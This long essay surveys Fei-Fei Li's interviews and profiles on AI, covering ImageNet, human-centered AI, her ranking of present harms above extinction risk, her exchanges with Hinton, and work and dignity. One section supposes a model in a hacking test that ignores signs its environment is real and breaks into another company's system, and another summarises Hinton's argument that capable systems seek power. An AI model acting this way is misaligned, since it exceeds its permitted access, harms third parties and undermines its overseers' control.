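# Fei-Fei Li's interviews and profiles on AI's promise and risks

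## Who Fei-Fei Li is and how the major profiles portray her

Fei-Fei Li is a computer scientist at Stanford University. She built ImageNet, the database of labelled pictures that set off the current era of AI, and co-founded Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. In November 2026 she became chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD. Most of what the public knows of her views on AI comes from interviews and magazine profiles, and their portrayals of her have varied considerably over eight years.

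### From ImageNet to AMD

Li grew up in Chengdu, China, and moved to Parsippany, New Jersey, at 16, speaking little English. A high school maths teacher lent her $20,000 to open a dry-cleaning shop for her parents, and while studying physics at Princeton she went home most weekends to help run it. She told Frueh (2024) in the journal Issues in Science and Technology that she was drawn to AI by the question "What is intelligence, and can we make intelligent machines?" She finished a doctorate at Caltech in 2005 and joined Stanford in 2009, according to *Fei-Fei Li*, her official biography at Stanford HAI, the institute she later helped to found.

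Researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, used to write one program to recognise dogs and another to recognise cats. Hempel (2018), in *Fei-Fei Li's Quest to Make AI Better for Humanity*, a long profile for Wired, describes how Li came to suspect that the field was held back by its data rather than its programs. Children learn to see by looking at countless things, and she thought computers might too. To build ImageNet, her team paid tens of thousands of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to label pictures. The team included images whose labels it already knew to catch workers who clicked on everything. ImageNet held 3.2 million images when the team published it in 2009, and later grew to 15 million.

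ImageNet got little attention at first. Then in 2010 Li's team turned it into an annual contest, in which researchers trained their programs on the same pictures and compared error rates. AlexNet, from Geoffrey Hinton's lab at the University of Toronto, won in 2012. It was a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units that adjusts the connections between them as it works through examples. Older programs relied on rules or features that people had chosen. AlexNet was far more accurate than anything before it. By Hempel's figures, the contest's error rate fell from 15 percent in 2012 to under 3 percent in 2017, its last year. Levy (2023), in *Fei-Fei Li Started an AI Revolution by Seeing Like an Algorithm*, suggests that ImageNet and AlexNet together started the boom that led to ChatGPT. AlexNet needed ImageNet's pictures, and few people saw what those pictures were good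 for until AlexNet used them.

From January 2017 to September 2018, Li took leave from Stanford to work as a vice president at Google and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, which sells computing to businesses. During her last months there, staff revolted over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Back at Stanford, she and the philosopher John Etchemendy, a former provost, launched the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) in 2019.

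In 2024 she and three colleagues founded World Labs, a company working on what she calls spatial intelligence, the ability of an AI system to understand three-dimensional space and act in it. AMD agreed to buy the company in September 2026 for $8.2 billion, and Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, linked the purchase to AMD's competition with Nvidia. AMD paid in stock and the deal closed on 16 November, Gioino (2026) reported in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*. Li is now an executive vice president and chief scientist and reports directly to AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). When the companies announced the deal, World Labs (2026) said that Li's co-founders Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall would continue to lead the team with her.

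### Human-centered AI, existential risk and present harms

"Human-centered AI" is Li's name for developing AI around human needs and values, with attention to individuals, communities and society. She was already using the adjective at Google, where she told MIT Technology Review that "we need to be much more human-centered." She meant this partly in a technical sense. AI at the time recognised patterns well but had little grasp of context, and she wanted systems that could communicate and collaborate with people.

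She later described the idea to Caltech as a set of pillars. The first is AI research that is inspired by human intelligence and draws on the brain and behavioural sciences. The second is augmentation, which means using AI to "enhance" what people can do rather than "replace" them. Her examples include taking people out of dangerous work and making them more productive. In the same answer, she granted that the worry about automation and jobs is fair.

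The debate that interviewers most often raise with Li is about existential risk and present harms. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Present harms are the damage that AI already does or is close to doing, such as disinformation, bias, loss of privacy and disruption of work. Hempel gives two examples of bias. Amazon had to abandon recruiting software that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women", and Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. People can worry about both existential risk and present harms, but attention and money are limited, and Li has had firm views on where they should go.

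### The reformer: Wired in 2018

Hempel's profile, published in November 2018, opens in June of that year, at one in the morning, with Li in her pajamas practising a speech in a Washington hotel room. A few hours later she testified before the House science committee alongside Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Timothy Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office. She was the only woman at the table. She spoke last and began, "There's nothing artificial about AI." She went on to say that people inspire it and create it, and that above all it affects people.

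The line is a play on words that also makes an argument. If people make AI, they are responsible for its faults, and the field can change what it builds by changing who builds it. Li made the same point at the hearing by quoting the philosopher Shannon Vallor: "Machine values are human values." She describes deep learning as "bias in, bias out". A network trained only on white faces will do badly on Black ones, and a team with no reason to notice may release it anyway.

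Hempel then quotes Li's best-known remark of the period. If the world woke up in twenty years to the same lack of diversity among AI's leaders and practitioners, Li said, "that would be my doomsday scenario." She was applying a word used by people who warned about extinction to the question of who gets hired and trained. To support the concern, Hempel reports that women earned 28 percent of American bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2000 and 18 percent in 2015, and that Li's own lab was still mostly male. Li's remedy was AI4ALL, a nonprofit that grew out of a summer camp for girls at Stanford. By 2018 it had camps at six universities, and the new one at Carnegie Mellon had drawn 900 applications for 20 places.

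The evidence that the remedy works is thin. Hempel mentions a student whose grandmother died because an ambulance came too late, and who later wrote a program to rank emergency calls by urgency. Hempel takes this as apparent confirmation that a personal perspective matters. The example suggests that people with different lives pick different problems, but it doesn't show that a more varied team builds less biased systems, and the doomsday remark depends on that claim.

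Hempel reports that Li thinks fears of existential risk get "too much weight and attention", but does not quote her saying so. Hempel then contrasts extinction with a "less melodramatic but more consequential question" about how people will work and live. This is also in Hempel's words, so it is hard to tell how much of the scorn was Li's. Hempel paraphrases Li's reason, which is that many of AI's creators had been boys with science-fiction dreams who imagined dangers out of *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*. Li saw nothing wrong with worrying about such things, but thought it showed a narrow view of what could go wrong. That may well explain why the field worried about some dangers and missed others, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings were correct.

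Hempel writes that in 2018 Li believed AI was spreading so fast that fairly soon nobody would be able to correct its course. "We have time," Li said, "but we have to act now." Her concern in this portrait was inequality and exclusion, whereas others feared extinction.

Hempel admires Li, though not uncritically. She remarks of Li's attempt to speak for ethics from inside Google that someone guarding the henhouse may still be a fox. Still, the profile presents Li above all as a reformer, and Wired's summary line describes her as "rebooting the field she helped invent."

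### The pioneer looks back: 2023

After ChatGPT's release, Li said in The Algorithm's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* that generative AI had woken the public up because people could now try it for themselves, and that companies had realised it could make them money. In November 2023 she published a memoir, *The Worlds I See*. Levy reports that she wrote a first draft during the pandemic as a book about AI, but Etchemendy told her to start again and put her own life in it, saying that plenty of technical people could write the other book.

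Levy's piece, also for Wired, is shorter than Hempel's and more critical of ImageNet. Hempel presents ImageNet as a triumph and bias as a problem in the field that Li has set out to fix. Levy links the two, calling ImageNet "ground zero for inculcating human bias into AI". Li's memoir supports this link. She writes of feeling a "twinge of culpability" at the news about Google's photo software, and says that an internet full of white, Western and often male images produces technology that "struggles to make sense of everyone". She was a little more guarded in conversation with Levy, telling him, "We didn't know nearly as much as we know today." Levy notes that her "we" included the whole field, not just her team. She was blunter in Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li*, an interview from the same week, where she called her own generation "much more naive and undereducated" than the students coming after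 it.

Li told Levy she was "cautiously optimistic" that technical fixes, governance and market demand would help solve the bias problem, though "confident would be too simple a word". He found the same tone when they discussed human extinction. Li did not want to give "a false sense that it's all going to be fine", but she did not want to spread gloom and doom either, "because humans need hope". That is milder than the view Hempel had reported five years earlier. Her answer is about how to talk to people, and it leaves open how likely she thought extinction was.

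Levy portrays Li as still wanting to change the field, now through public funding. In June 2023, she and a small group met President Biden in San Francisco. She urged him to fund "moonshots", projects on the scale of ImageNet, in universities and government, so that the next breakthrough would not have to come from a company. She said Biden "didn't write a check right there" but was engaged.

### The founder: TIME and the business press, 2023 to 2026

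TIME published its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI on 7 September 2023 (Jacobs, 2023, *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*). Li was on it, and Stanford AI Lab (2023) publicly congratulated her. She was also on the 2025 list, among the "shapers". That December, TIME named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. The cover imitates the old photograph of workmen eating lunch on a girder. Li sits on the beam with seven others, all company chiefs, including Lisa Su, whose company would buy Li's within a year. In its report on the cover, Fortune (2025) described Li as an AI pioneer who had launched her own startup. Stanford HAI's notice of the same honour cited ImageNet and "her advocacy for human-centered AI".

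Li's entry on TIME's August 2026 list, *Fei-Fei Li* (2026), completes the change. The reporter, Harry Booth, starts with her case for spatial intelligence. She argues that someone could read every book about basketball and still not know how to shoot a free throw, and that language models, trained mostly on text and flat images, have a version of that problem. Booth then describes Marble, a World Labs model that turns text, pictures or video into a scene the user can move through, and its possible uses in robot training and design. He writes nothing about risk or regulation. The entry mentions her role at Stanford HAI only in a line under her name and in half a sentence.

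According to a disclosure at the end, World Labs' investors include Marc Benioff, TIME's owner and co-chair, and Salesforce, the company he runs. That connection is relevant, but the entry does not read like an advertisement. Booth calls Marble "more a demonstration than something ready for mass-consumption" and says that the illusion begins to break when a user wanders too far from the starting point. The entry is only three paragraphs long, which may explain some of what he left out.

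Journalists' and hosts' introductions of her changed in the same way. In 2024, Quartz introduced her as the creator of ImageNet, an adviser to the Biden administration on AI policy and co-director of Stanford HAI. The introduction in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026), a podcast from the investment firm a16z, begins with "co-founder and CEO of World Labs" and omits Stanford HAI. Fortune's short 2026 profile, *Fei-Fei Li*, mostly covers ImageNet, World Labs and the company's funding, but also calls her a leading voice for human-centered AI.

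Some of this reflects her career, since she had no company to write about in 2018. But she kept arguing in public after she founded one. Stanford HAI's page lists a briefing to the UN Security Council in December 2024, a piece on AI governance in the Financial Times in February 2025 and, in July 2026, a month before TIME's entry, a policy paper on governing the kind of model that World Labs builds. It was mostly the short profiles that left out her continuing work as a reformer.

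### "Godmother of AI"

Neither Wired piece calls Li the "godmother of AI," the nickname that headlines now often put before her name. Bloomberg used it in a headline by October 2023, and Fortune used it in headlines about the AMD purchase and her latest podcast. The nickname pairs her with Hinton, whom the press calls the godfather of AI. In a November profile about her years in the dry-cleaning shop, Fortune (2025) traces it to ImageNet and AlexNet but confuses the order of events, writing that AlexNet's success led Hinton to develop neural networks. AlexNet was itself a neural network, developed in Hinton's lab.

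Li has never been comfortable with the title. "I would never call myself that," she told CBS News, adding that she did not know how to balance her discomfort against the fact that "men are always called godfathers of something." In November 2023, she told the Guardian that she accepts the name to recognise women's contributions to the field.

### Main interviews, 2023 to 2026

- 7 November 2023: Stanford HAI, on the memoir
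- 10 November 2023: Steven Levy, Wired
- 11 November 2023: People I (Mostly) Admire's *My God, This Is a Transformative Power* (2023), a podcast
- Spring 2024: Sara Frueh, Issues in Science and Technology
- 2024: Bloomberg Technology Summit
- 23 May 2025: *Firing Line with Margaret Hoover*, PBS
- 9 December 2025: *The Tim Ferriss Show*, a podcast hosted by Ferriss
- 28 July 2026: a16z podcast, with Martin Casado
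- 10 August 2026: *Huberman Lab*, a podcast
- 1 December 2026: *The Builders with Walter Isaacson*, a podcast

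## Which AI risks are urgent: extinction or present harms

Li's answer to the extinction question has changed little since the autumn of 2023, when she was promoting her memoir and first appeared on stage with Geoffrey Hinton. She thinks extinction is a reasonable subject to discuss and that other dangers should come first. She usually gives her reasons in pieces. Put together, they run roughly like this:

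1. AI already does serious harm, and some of that harm could be catastrophic for society.
2. People have limited attention and money to spend on AI's risks.
3. Extinction is a fair question, but a less urgent one.
4. Present harms should therefore come first.

### Her case for present harms

When The Algorithm, MIT Technology Review's newsletter, asked her about Hinton's warnings in November 2023, Li said "I absolutely respect that" but called other "catastrophic risks to society" "more pressing and urgent". She listed misinformation, disruption of work, bias and loss of privacy. She also considered the growing dominance of a few companies a major risk, since a large model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, more than universities could afford.

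Li's word "catastrophic" means that she regards present harms as a catastrophe too, rather than as nuisances. According to the Ottawa Business Journal, she grew "personally anxious" around 2018, after the news that Cambridge Analytica had paid a Facebook app developer for personal information on about 87 million users and used it to target American voters. That example shows that the harm is real, but it is weaker evidence of catastrophe because it is hard to know how many votes the targeting changed.

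Li usually raises the point about limited attention as a complaint. In Science Friday's *An AI Leader's Human-Centered Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a radio interview, she told the host Ira Flatow that there was an "imbalance" between discussion of social risks and of the "existential crisis", and that she felt responsible for speaking up about it. In June 2026, in Bloomberg Live's *World Labs' Fei-Fei Li on Creating Large World Models* (2026), she objected that doomism and utopianism together dominate the discussion.

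Flatow also asked Li whether this meant she did not believe AI poses an existential threat. Li wanted to be "more nuanced". She said that as a scholar she respected the discussion, and compared it with the work of Stanford colleagues who study anything from the archaeology of the Roman Empire to the bacteria in human bodies. The comparison is courteous, but it treats existential risk as a subject to study rather than a problem that requires action. She said the more urgent risks "as of now" were social ones. Her wording allows for that order to change, but she did not tell Flatow what would change it.

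### What the headlines made of it

Li denies that worrying about extinction is silly, but she says that it is not the priority and that public talk about it is overblown. Headlines tend to conflate these three views.

In her November 2023 Guardian interview, Li stressed that she was talking about the urgency of existential risk, not calling the concern silly. *I'm More Concerned About the Risks That are Here and Now*, Stanford HAI's notice of that interview, likewise describes existential worries as "not her priority".

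Li was sharper at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in 2024, where the journalist Emily Chang asked whether extinction, bad actors or bias worried her most. In Coconote's transcript, *Dr. Fei-Fei Li's Insights on AI*, Li first named "catastrophic social risks that are much more immediate". She then added the "overhyping of human extinction risk", which she thought had been "blown out of control". She said the idea of extinction "belongs to the world of sci-fi" but that there was nothing wrong with pondering it. Later she accused people of "over-indexing" on extinction and said the media amplify the few who talk about gloom and doom.

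The resulting Quartz story, *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse*, also reported that Li considers extinction unlikely. She may, but in the transcript she never says how likely she thinks it is. Someone could put the risk at one in ten and still find the coverage hysterical, or think the coverage about right and still choose to work on bias.

Still, the Quartz writer had some excuse, because "sci-fi" is an odd word for a risk one takes seriously. Calling a risk overhyped also implies that one has a better estimate of it, and Li did not offer one on stage.

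### AI as a tool

Li's view of what AI is helps explain her ranking. That view goes back to the line about machine values that she took from Shannon Vallor for her 2018 testimony. She explained it most fully six years later, when Frueh asked her in *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values* what it means to develop AI in a human-centered way. Li replied that it means "recognizing AI is a tool" and that tools "don't have independent values", so people must develop and govern AI responsibly.

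Li applies this view quite strictly. When Frueh asked what worried her about AI's future, she said the question was really about humanity's future, since nobody talks about the future of electricity or steam. If she ever feels low about it, she said, the cause is people, not the technology. She gave a similar answer to Chang, who had asked the summit's audience whether they trusted tech companies to develop AI safely and found that nobody chose full trust. Li declined to rank the companies and said she trusted "the collective system we create together", as the American founders had trusted a system over any one person. Her line about tools was still circulating in August 2026, when *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) made it a quote of the day.

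If AI is a tool in this sense, then extinction by AI would be something people caused through malice or carelessness. Responsible developers and sound institutions would be the way to prevent it, as with other misuse, and this work would hardly need a separate field.

"Its values are human values" is hard to fault as a statement about responsibility, since a company shouldn't be able to blame its model. It is also a fair account of where a model's behavior comes from, because people choose the data and the training. But it fails as a prediction that AI will do only what its makers want. In Li's own field, Google's photo software produced racist labels that nobody at the company wanted.

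Flatow pressed her on the same point, saying that people see these systems as intelligent tools and fear that they may become more intelligent than the toolmakers. Li answered that new things are frightening, and that fire, electricity and the personal computer had all caused anxiety. She granted that AI is "an intelligent piece of tool", in that it finds patterns and helps to make decisions, but held that it is still a tool. Her answer may explain why people are afraid, but it does not show that they are wrong to be. Fire can get out of control, but it can't anticipate how people will try to contain it, as a system more intelligent than its makers might.

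She had a better argument at a museum talk in September 2024. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI*, she said that hyperbole about existential harm ignores that AI is a physical system that sits in data centres and depends on human society. (She was equally critical of people who think AI is all good, calling them ignorant of the past.) AI does depend on the people who supply its buildings, chips and electricity, which limits what it can do. How much safety this provides depends on whether those people would notice trouble in time and be willing to switch off something their businesses rely on.

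### Two conversations with Hinton

Hinton has twice put the opposing case to her in person, both times in Toronto. Radical Ventures, an investment firm where Li was scientific partner, hosted the first conversation in October 2023 before an audience of hundreds, with thousands more online. The talk opened a course for AI researchers who wanted to found companies. The conversation was friendly and was not staged as a debate.

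Hinton argued, according to the Ottawa Business Journal, that a system with a goal will set itself subgoals because that is an efficient way to work. One subgoal helps with almost anything: "if you want to get anything done, get more power". If systems much more intelligent than people want control, people won't be able to stop them from getting it. He concluded that people have to find a way to keep such systems from ever wanting control.

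This challenges the premise that AI is a tool, because the machine wouldn't need values of its own. A goal that a person gave it for good reasons would be enough. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li draw thousands* gives another of Hinton's reasons for concern. AI systems can take in vast amounts of data and instantly share what they learn with one another, which he thinks could one day make them more intelligent than people.

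Li does not directly answer the argument about power in either report. Speaking about 2018, she said "we've got so many catastrophic risks and we need to get on this." She called for investment in public institutions. She said she felt "a sense of urgency of responsibility" rather than "delusional optimism", and she thought people had "a fighting chance" of creating a better future.

Li and Hinton both thought that the world was starting to listen. Hinton listed many of the same dangers as Li, including bias, joblessness and fake news, but added extinction.

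Hinton and Li met again in autumn 2025 at the University of Toronto conference "Who's Afraid of AI?" By then Hinton was asking how people could live alongside systems that surpass them. According to the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*, he proposed a "maternal AI" that would care about people and protect them from systems that did not. His aim was a more powerful AI that is "not going to want to replace us". Li again stressed shared responsibility. She suggested that people stop talking about what they fear and ask "what can we do with AI?" She was especially hopeful about teaching and learning.

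Hinton was asking what the machines will want, while Li was asking what people will do. If AI is a tool, as Li holds, his question looks confused, because a tool wants nothing. But a maternal AI would be an attempt to build human values into a machine, which ought to appeal to Li, who thinks machine values come from people. They disagree over whether this is a hard problem that needs solving early or something that responsible developers will deal with as they go.

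### Mishal Husain's questions

Husain interviewed Li in London in November 2025 for Bloomberg's *The Godmother of AI Didn't Expect It to Be This Massive* (2025). Li called AI a "civilizational technology" because it will touch everyone's life and work. When Husain asked whether it would do so in bad ways as well as good, Li said that technology is a double-edged sword. People may deliberately misuse their tools, or the tools "might have unintended consequences".

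Husain then pointed out that very few companies, most of them American, hold the power over this technology. "You are right," Li said. She wanted to see it "much more democratized" and wanted everyone to feel they could influence it. Husain reminded her that she was a tech chief executive herself, with a young company reportedly worth a billion dollars, and Li laughed and said yes.

If AI is a tool that carries human values, the question about power is harder than it may look, because it matters a great deal whose values those are. By Husain's description, they are the values of the staff and owners of a few firms. Li replied that whoever builds AI should do it responsibly, which is good advice, but the firms are free to ignore it.

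### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Li's second premise, that attention is limited, supports her conclusion only if work on extinction takes something away from work on present harms. Some people are sure it does. On the day of the first Toronto talk, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, wrote that spending time and resources on stoking existential fear "has served as a distraction". Three years later, Lennard (2026) made a similar charge from the left in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that when the public is offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption, it is being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

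Talk of extinction plausibly draws attention away from present harms in the news, where space is limited and a story about the end of humanity will usually be chosen over one about biased recruiting software. This is less plausible in research. Checking a recruiting program for bias and studying whether a model might seek control are different jobs, often done by different people, so stopping one wouldn't automatically provide staff for the other. The same person can also warn about both, as Hinton did in a single evening.

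Among governments, attention to present harms may even have crowded out concern about extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes policymakers as tending to dismiss existential concerns as overblown and speculative. International conferences in 2023 and 2024 did focus on AI safety, but at the 2025 summit in Paris policymakers moved away from existential risks. Li's complaint about imbalance was reasonable in 2023, but by 2025 it no longer described what governments were doing, even if it still applied to the press.

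### How long preparation takes

Li treats "urgent" as meaning "happening now or soon". That definition works for immediate problems like a burst pipe, but for slower ones, the time needed to prepare also matters. If a danger is fifteen years away and the defence takes twenty years to build, work that starts today is already five years late. Work on a nearer danger can wait longer than it seems if the fix is quick.

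Li has reasoned this way herself. In 2018, her "doomsday scenario" was twenty years away, yet she was already backing summer camps to prevent it. That made sense, since a pupil may need about that long to become the head of a lab. If learning to control very capable systems also takes a long time, that work should start early too.

She could reply that nobody can usefully prepare for a machine that doesn't exist, whereas work on disinformation helps immediately. That reply is fairly strong, but it becomes weaker once researchers can study existing systems that do things their makers did not intend.

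### When a tool does what nobody chose

A hypothetical case is a harder test of the premise that AI is a tool than the photo software is. Suppose a company wants to know how well its model can hack. Its engineers tell the model that everything around it is a simulation, but mistakenly leave it connected to the internet. The model comes across signs that its surroundings are real, continues its task and breaks into another company's system.

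This looks like human error on Li's view of AI, because people gave the model a task, told it something false and left a connection open. On that view, the damage is one of the "unintended consequences" she mentioned to Husain, the company is responsible for it, and the remedy is to run tests more carefully.

The other reading gives more weight to the signs the model passed over. No engineer decided that it should continue despite them. On this reading, safer tests are not enough. Someone also has to find out why the model behaved that way and train it differently.

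Both readings are partly right. People are to blame for the break-in, because a correct set-up would have prevented it. But even with a correct set-up, the recklessness would still have been there until some other mistake exposed it. This is a problem for the tool premise, which accounts for who is responsible for the break-in but would not have led anyone to expect it.

Such a break-in would differ greatly from what Hinton fears, since the model is only pursuing a task that people set. But it somewhat resembles the start of his argument, in which a system with an ordinary goal takes more access than its makers intended.

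A model that breaks into a real system despite signs that it is exceeding its limits would also be hard to place in Li's ranking. The break-in is a present harm, but people who worry about permanent loss of control would also want to study why the model disregarded those signs. That research would serve both causes, so there is little need to decide which to put first in cases like this.

### Silicon Valley's warnings: The Circuit, August 2026

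Li's criticism had a new target by the time she appeared on Bloomberg's interview show The Circuit in August 2026. *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* ("AI grows stronger, and people grow more afraid"), a Chinese account by 小小 (2026), reports that she attacked Silicon Valley's extreme stories about human extinction and about artificial general intelligence ruling over people. She named no company or executive. She said that such talk distracts from real policy work and that anyone who thinks they know better than everyone else what is best for humanity is dangerous.

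The last point is new. In 2023 she disagreed respectfully with Hinton, who had left Google so that he could speak freely, about which risk to deal with first. Now she was raising the issue of power, and talking about people who warn of extinction while building ever stronger models. That concern is fair to raise, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings are true, because a company can have selfish reasons for saying something correct.

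In an interview that Bloomberg News published on 19 August, she also warned that the American backlash against AI threatened technological progress worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *World Labs CEO Says US Must Set Good Example on AI*. The backlash threatened her business too, as World Labs had raised $1 billion that February. She partly blamed her own profession, and told The Circuit that she sometimes reproached herself for communicating badly with the public.

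Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a different explanation a few days earlier. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he agreed that the public's negative view of AI is a big problem but did not think leaders' warnings were the main cause. He called it "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry that goes back decades. He had an obvious interest in that answer, but there is some support for it. 环球网's *李飞飞：科技从业者应讲清人工智能的价值与益处* (2026), a Chinese report on Li's Bloomberg News interview, cites a Pew survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and describes local opposition to data centres over water and energy. Objections to a data centre's water use are about a present harm and don't depend on a fear of extinction.

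Within weeks the extinction debate had reached a far larger audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, drew more than 110 million views. Coxon accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Li's criticism fits executives who issue warnings while they keep building AI, but it fits much less well with Coxon, who had stopped building it and was warning the public about the companies.

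## Human dignity at work and in war

Li wants people to worry first about present harms, including the disruption of work, and she usually explains the stakes in terms of dignity and agency. In September 2026 she told Bloomberg's television channel that AI is really about people and their dignity, agency and responsibility, according to 凤凰网's *李飞飞谈AI安全* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Few people oppose dignity or agency, so it matters what the two words rule out.

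### What she means by dignity and agency

Li's idea of dignity owes a lot to her experience of hospitals. She told Frueh that she had spent three decades looking after an ailing parent, and later two, as "home nurse, translator, case manager, advocate". She learned that health care is "people caring for people", and that patients need care that is safe, prompt and dignified. She also applies the word to work. She said that, for the individual, AI "can empower or harm human dignity", and immediately went on to discuss jobs, opportunity and creativity. Dignity in this sense means being treated as someone who matters, whether as a patient or an employee. In the a16z podcast *The Worlds She Sees with Godmother of AI, Fei-Fei Li*, Li and Pande (2023) discussed a "Dignity Economy", in which technology would improve people's lives rather than undermine them.

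Agency is people's power to decide for themselves and stay responsible for what they do with AI. In a 2023 interview with Stanford HAI about her memoir, Li said AI's effects will be so profound that "the agency must remain within us". She said "it would be a freefall" if people gave it up.

The word "us" is a problem because it covers both the hospital director who buys a monitoring system and the nurses under its cameras. The director is exercising agency, and the nurses may have less of it afterwards. Li addressed part of this problem in August 2026 on the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman's podcast, Huberman Lab, in the episode *Using AI to Increase Your Intelligence & Enrich Humanity*. In 量子位's *李飞飞最新访谈* (2026), an AI-edited Chinese version of the conversation, she says a few technology companies must not make decisions for the whole of society. That principle protects the public from the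 companies, but it does little for a nurse whose own hospital made the decision.

### Hospital sensors and the nurses who use them

Li's main example of augmenting people rather than replacing them is a sensor in a patient's room. She told Frueh that there aren't enough nurses and that care for the elderly is even worse off. A nurse can't watch every room at once, but a sensor could act as "a pair of eyes" that detects a patient falling and alerts a person. Other software could monitor lab results for changes or answer patients' questions, while nurses would still provide the care.

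An older project of hers is less comfortable. Hempel describes a camera system that Li's group developed with Stanford's medical school to monitor a hand-washing station in intensive care and alert staff who forgot to scrub properly. The aim was to reduce infections, which is plainly good for patients. But this camera watches the nurse. A hospital could use the pictures to remind someone at the end of a long shift, or it could save them for that person's next appraisal. (Patients have dignity to lose as well, since a camera that can see someone fall can also see them undress.)

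Li mostly treats augmentation as a matter of design, promoting research that sets out to help workers. The designer's aim does matter, since a system that alerts a nurse is useless without a nurse. But whether the system augments people also depends on the employer. With the same system, a hospital can keep all its nurses, who then have more time for each patient, or it can cut the night shift.

Asking the nurses would be better, at least about dignity, because they know whether the alerts feel like help or surveillance. Their answers would be less useful about replacement, because the nurses who lost the night shift and those the hospital decided not to hire aren't there to ask.

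Whether AI eliminates jobs, then, depends mostly on what employers decide. Hospital sensors are a favourable example because a hospital that can't find enough nurses has little reason to get rid of any. Hempel contrasts Li's vision of AI that frees up nurses' time with AI that automates a shopping trip and eliminates the cashier. But a shop owner with plenty of applicants might buy a tool meant to help cashiers and use it to employ fewer of them.

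### Seven years of objecting to "replace"

Li has long been trying to change the language used about AI. In a 2019 interview for New America's *AI and the future of work, policy and geopolitics*, she asked her interviewer, Anne-Marie Slaughter, which verb the public associates with AI. Slaughter tried "learning" and then "computing". When Li explained that she meant AI's consequences, Slaughter offered "displacing", the answer Li wanted. Li said she hoped to change the verb to "augment and enhance".

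"We cannot pretend that today's jobs will not change," Li said. She cited a McKinsey report that, as she recalled, estimated that existing technology could automate half of the tasks in various jobs even if all progress stopped. She stressed that the estimate was for tasks, not whole jobs, and that most jobs involve many tasks. She was then serving on California's Future of Work Commission, and one of the questions she thought the commission should ask was "How is it monitoring labor?"

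The distinction between tasks and jobs is a good one, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose ten people in an office each spend half their time on work that a program can do. Their employer can keep all ten and get more done, or keep five and get the same amount done. Nobody can predict which the employer will choose from the share of tasks the program can do.

On *Huberman Lab*, Li argued that machines can't stand in for people because AI learns only from what people have recorded. Much of what a person feels is never recorded, such as the childhood memory that seeing a particular cup brings back. She added that a system that offers comforting words is following learned patterns of language and feels no empathy. She had earlier told Frueh that it was not clear there was "a mathematical path" to love and compassion.

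If Li is right, a machine can't be a nurse in the full sense. But her argument is about what machines lack, not what employers will pay for, so it doesn't show that nurses' jobs are safe. A hospital in financial trouble may decide that a chatbot that sounds kind is good enough, and some patients may not mind.

In 2026, Li still said that hearing "replace" applied to AI made her uncomfortable, and that the public should think of AI as enhancing people. She added that this was at least what she hoped AI would be. She described AI as a means to a good society in which everyone can grow and flourish. These remarks appear in 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (October 2026), a Chinese account of her conversation with Dawn Nakagawa, president of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The conversation took place before AMD bought World Labs and is probably the episode of the institute's *Futurology* podcast titled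 "Letting Robots Know Where They Stand".

That qualification matters. Li is entitled to campaign for her hope, which can guide what engineers build and what governments fund, but it isn't a forecast, and the Chinese reporters tended to turn it into one. 凤凰网 introduces the conversation by saying that Li bluntly said AI cannot replace humans, and 量子位 chose a headline that translates roughly as "How could AI replace people?" Someone who has just lost a job to software would find either version hard to take. "Replace" is sometimes the accurate word, and avoiding it then wouldn't show much respect for that person's dignity.

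### Productivity and young workers

Li is more convincing when she talks about who benefits. She told Frueh that, as a technologist, she "absolutely" believed in increased productivity, but that it "doesn't automatically translate into shared prosperity". She repeated the point to the historian Stephen Kotkin in the Hoover Institution's *Fei-Fei Li On Curiosity, Audacity, And The Quest For Artificial Intelligence*, an episode of the series *Only in America* dated 21 October 2026. In 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese version, she says that rapid productivity growth does not by itself spread wealth and opportunity. She is most pained that the technology is leaving teachers behind, from primary schools to universities.

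To reconstruct her reasoning, suppose AI lets an accountant do five days' work in three. The firm can raise the accountant's pay, shorten the work week, lower its prices, pay its owners more or hire fewer accountants. Its choice depends on competition, the law and how easily the accountant could find another job, not on the software.

People starting their careers have the least bargaining power, and the 2026 evidence on how AI affects them is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found a similar pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but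 total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

Statistics Canada was more doubtful, finding no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring there had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. The three results don't necessarily conflict, since the countries and measures differ. But the Canadian figures make it harder to blame AI for all of young people's trouble finding work.

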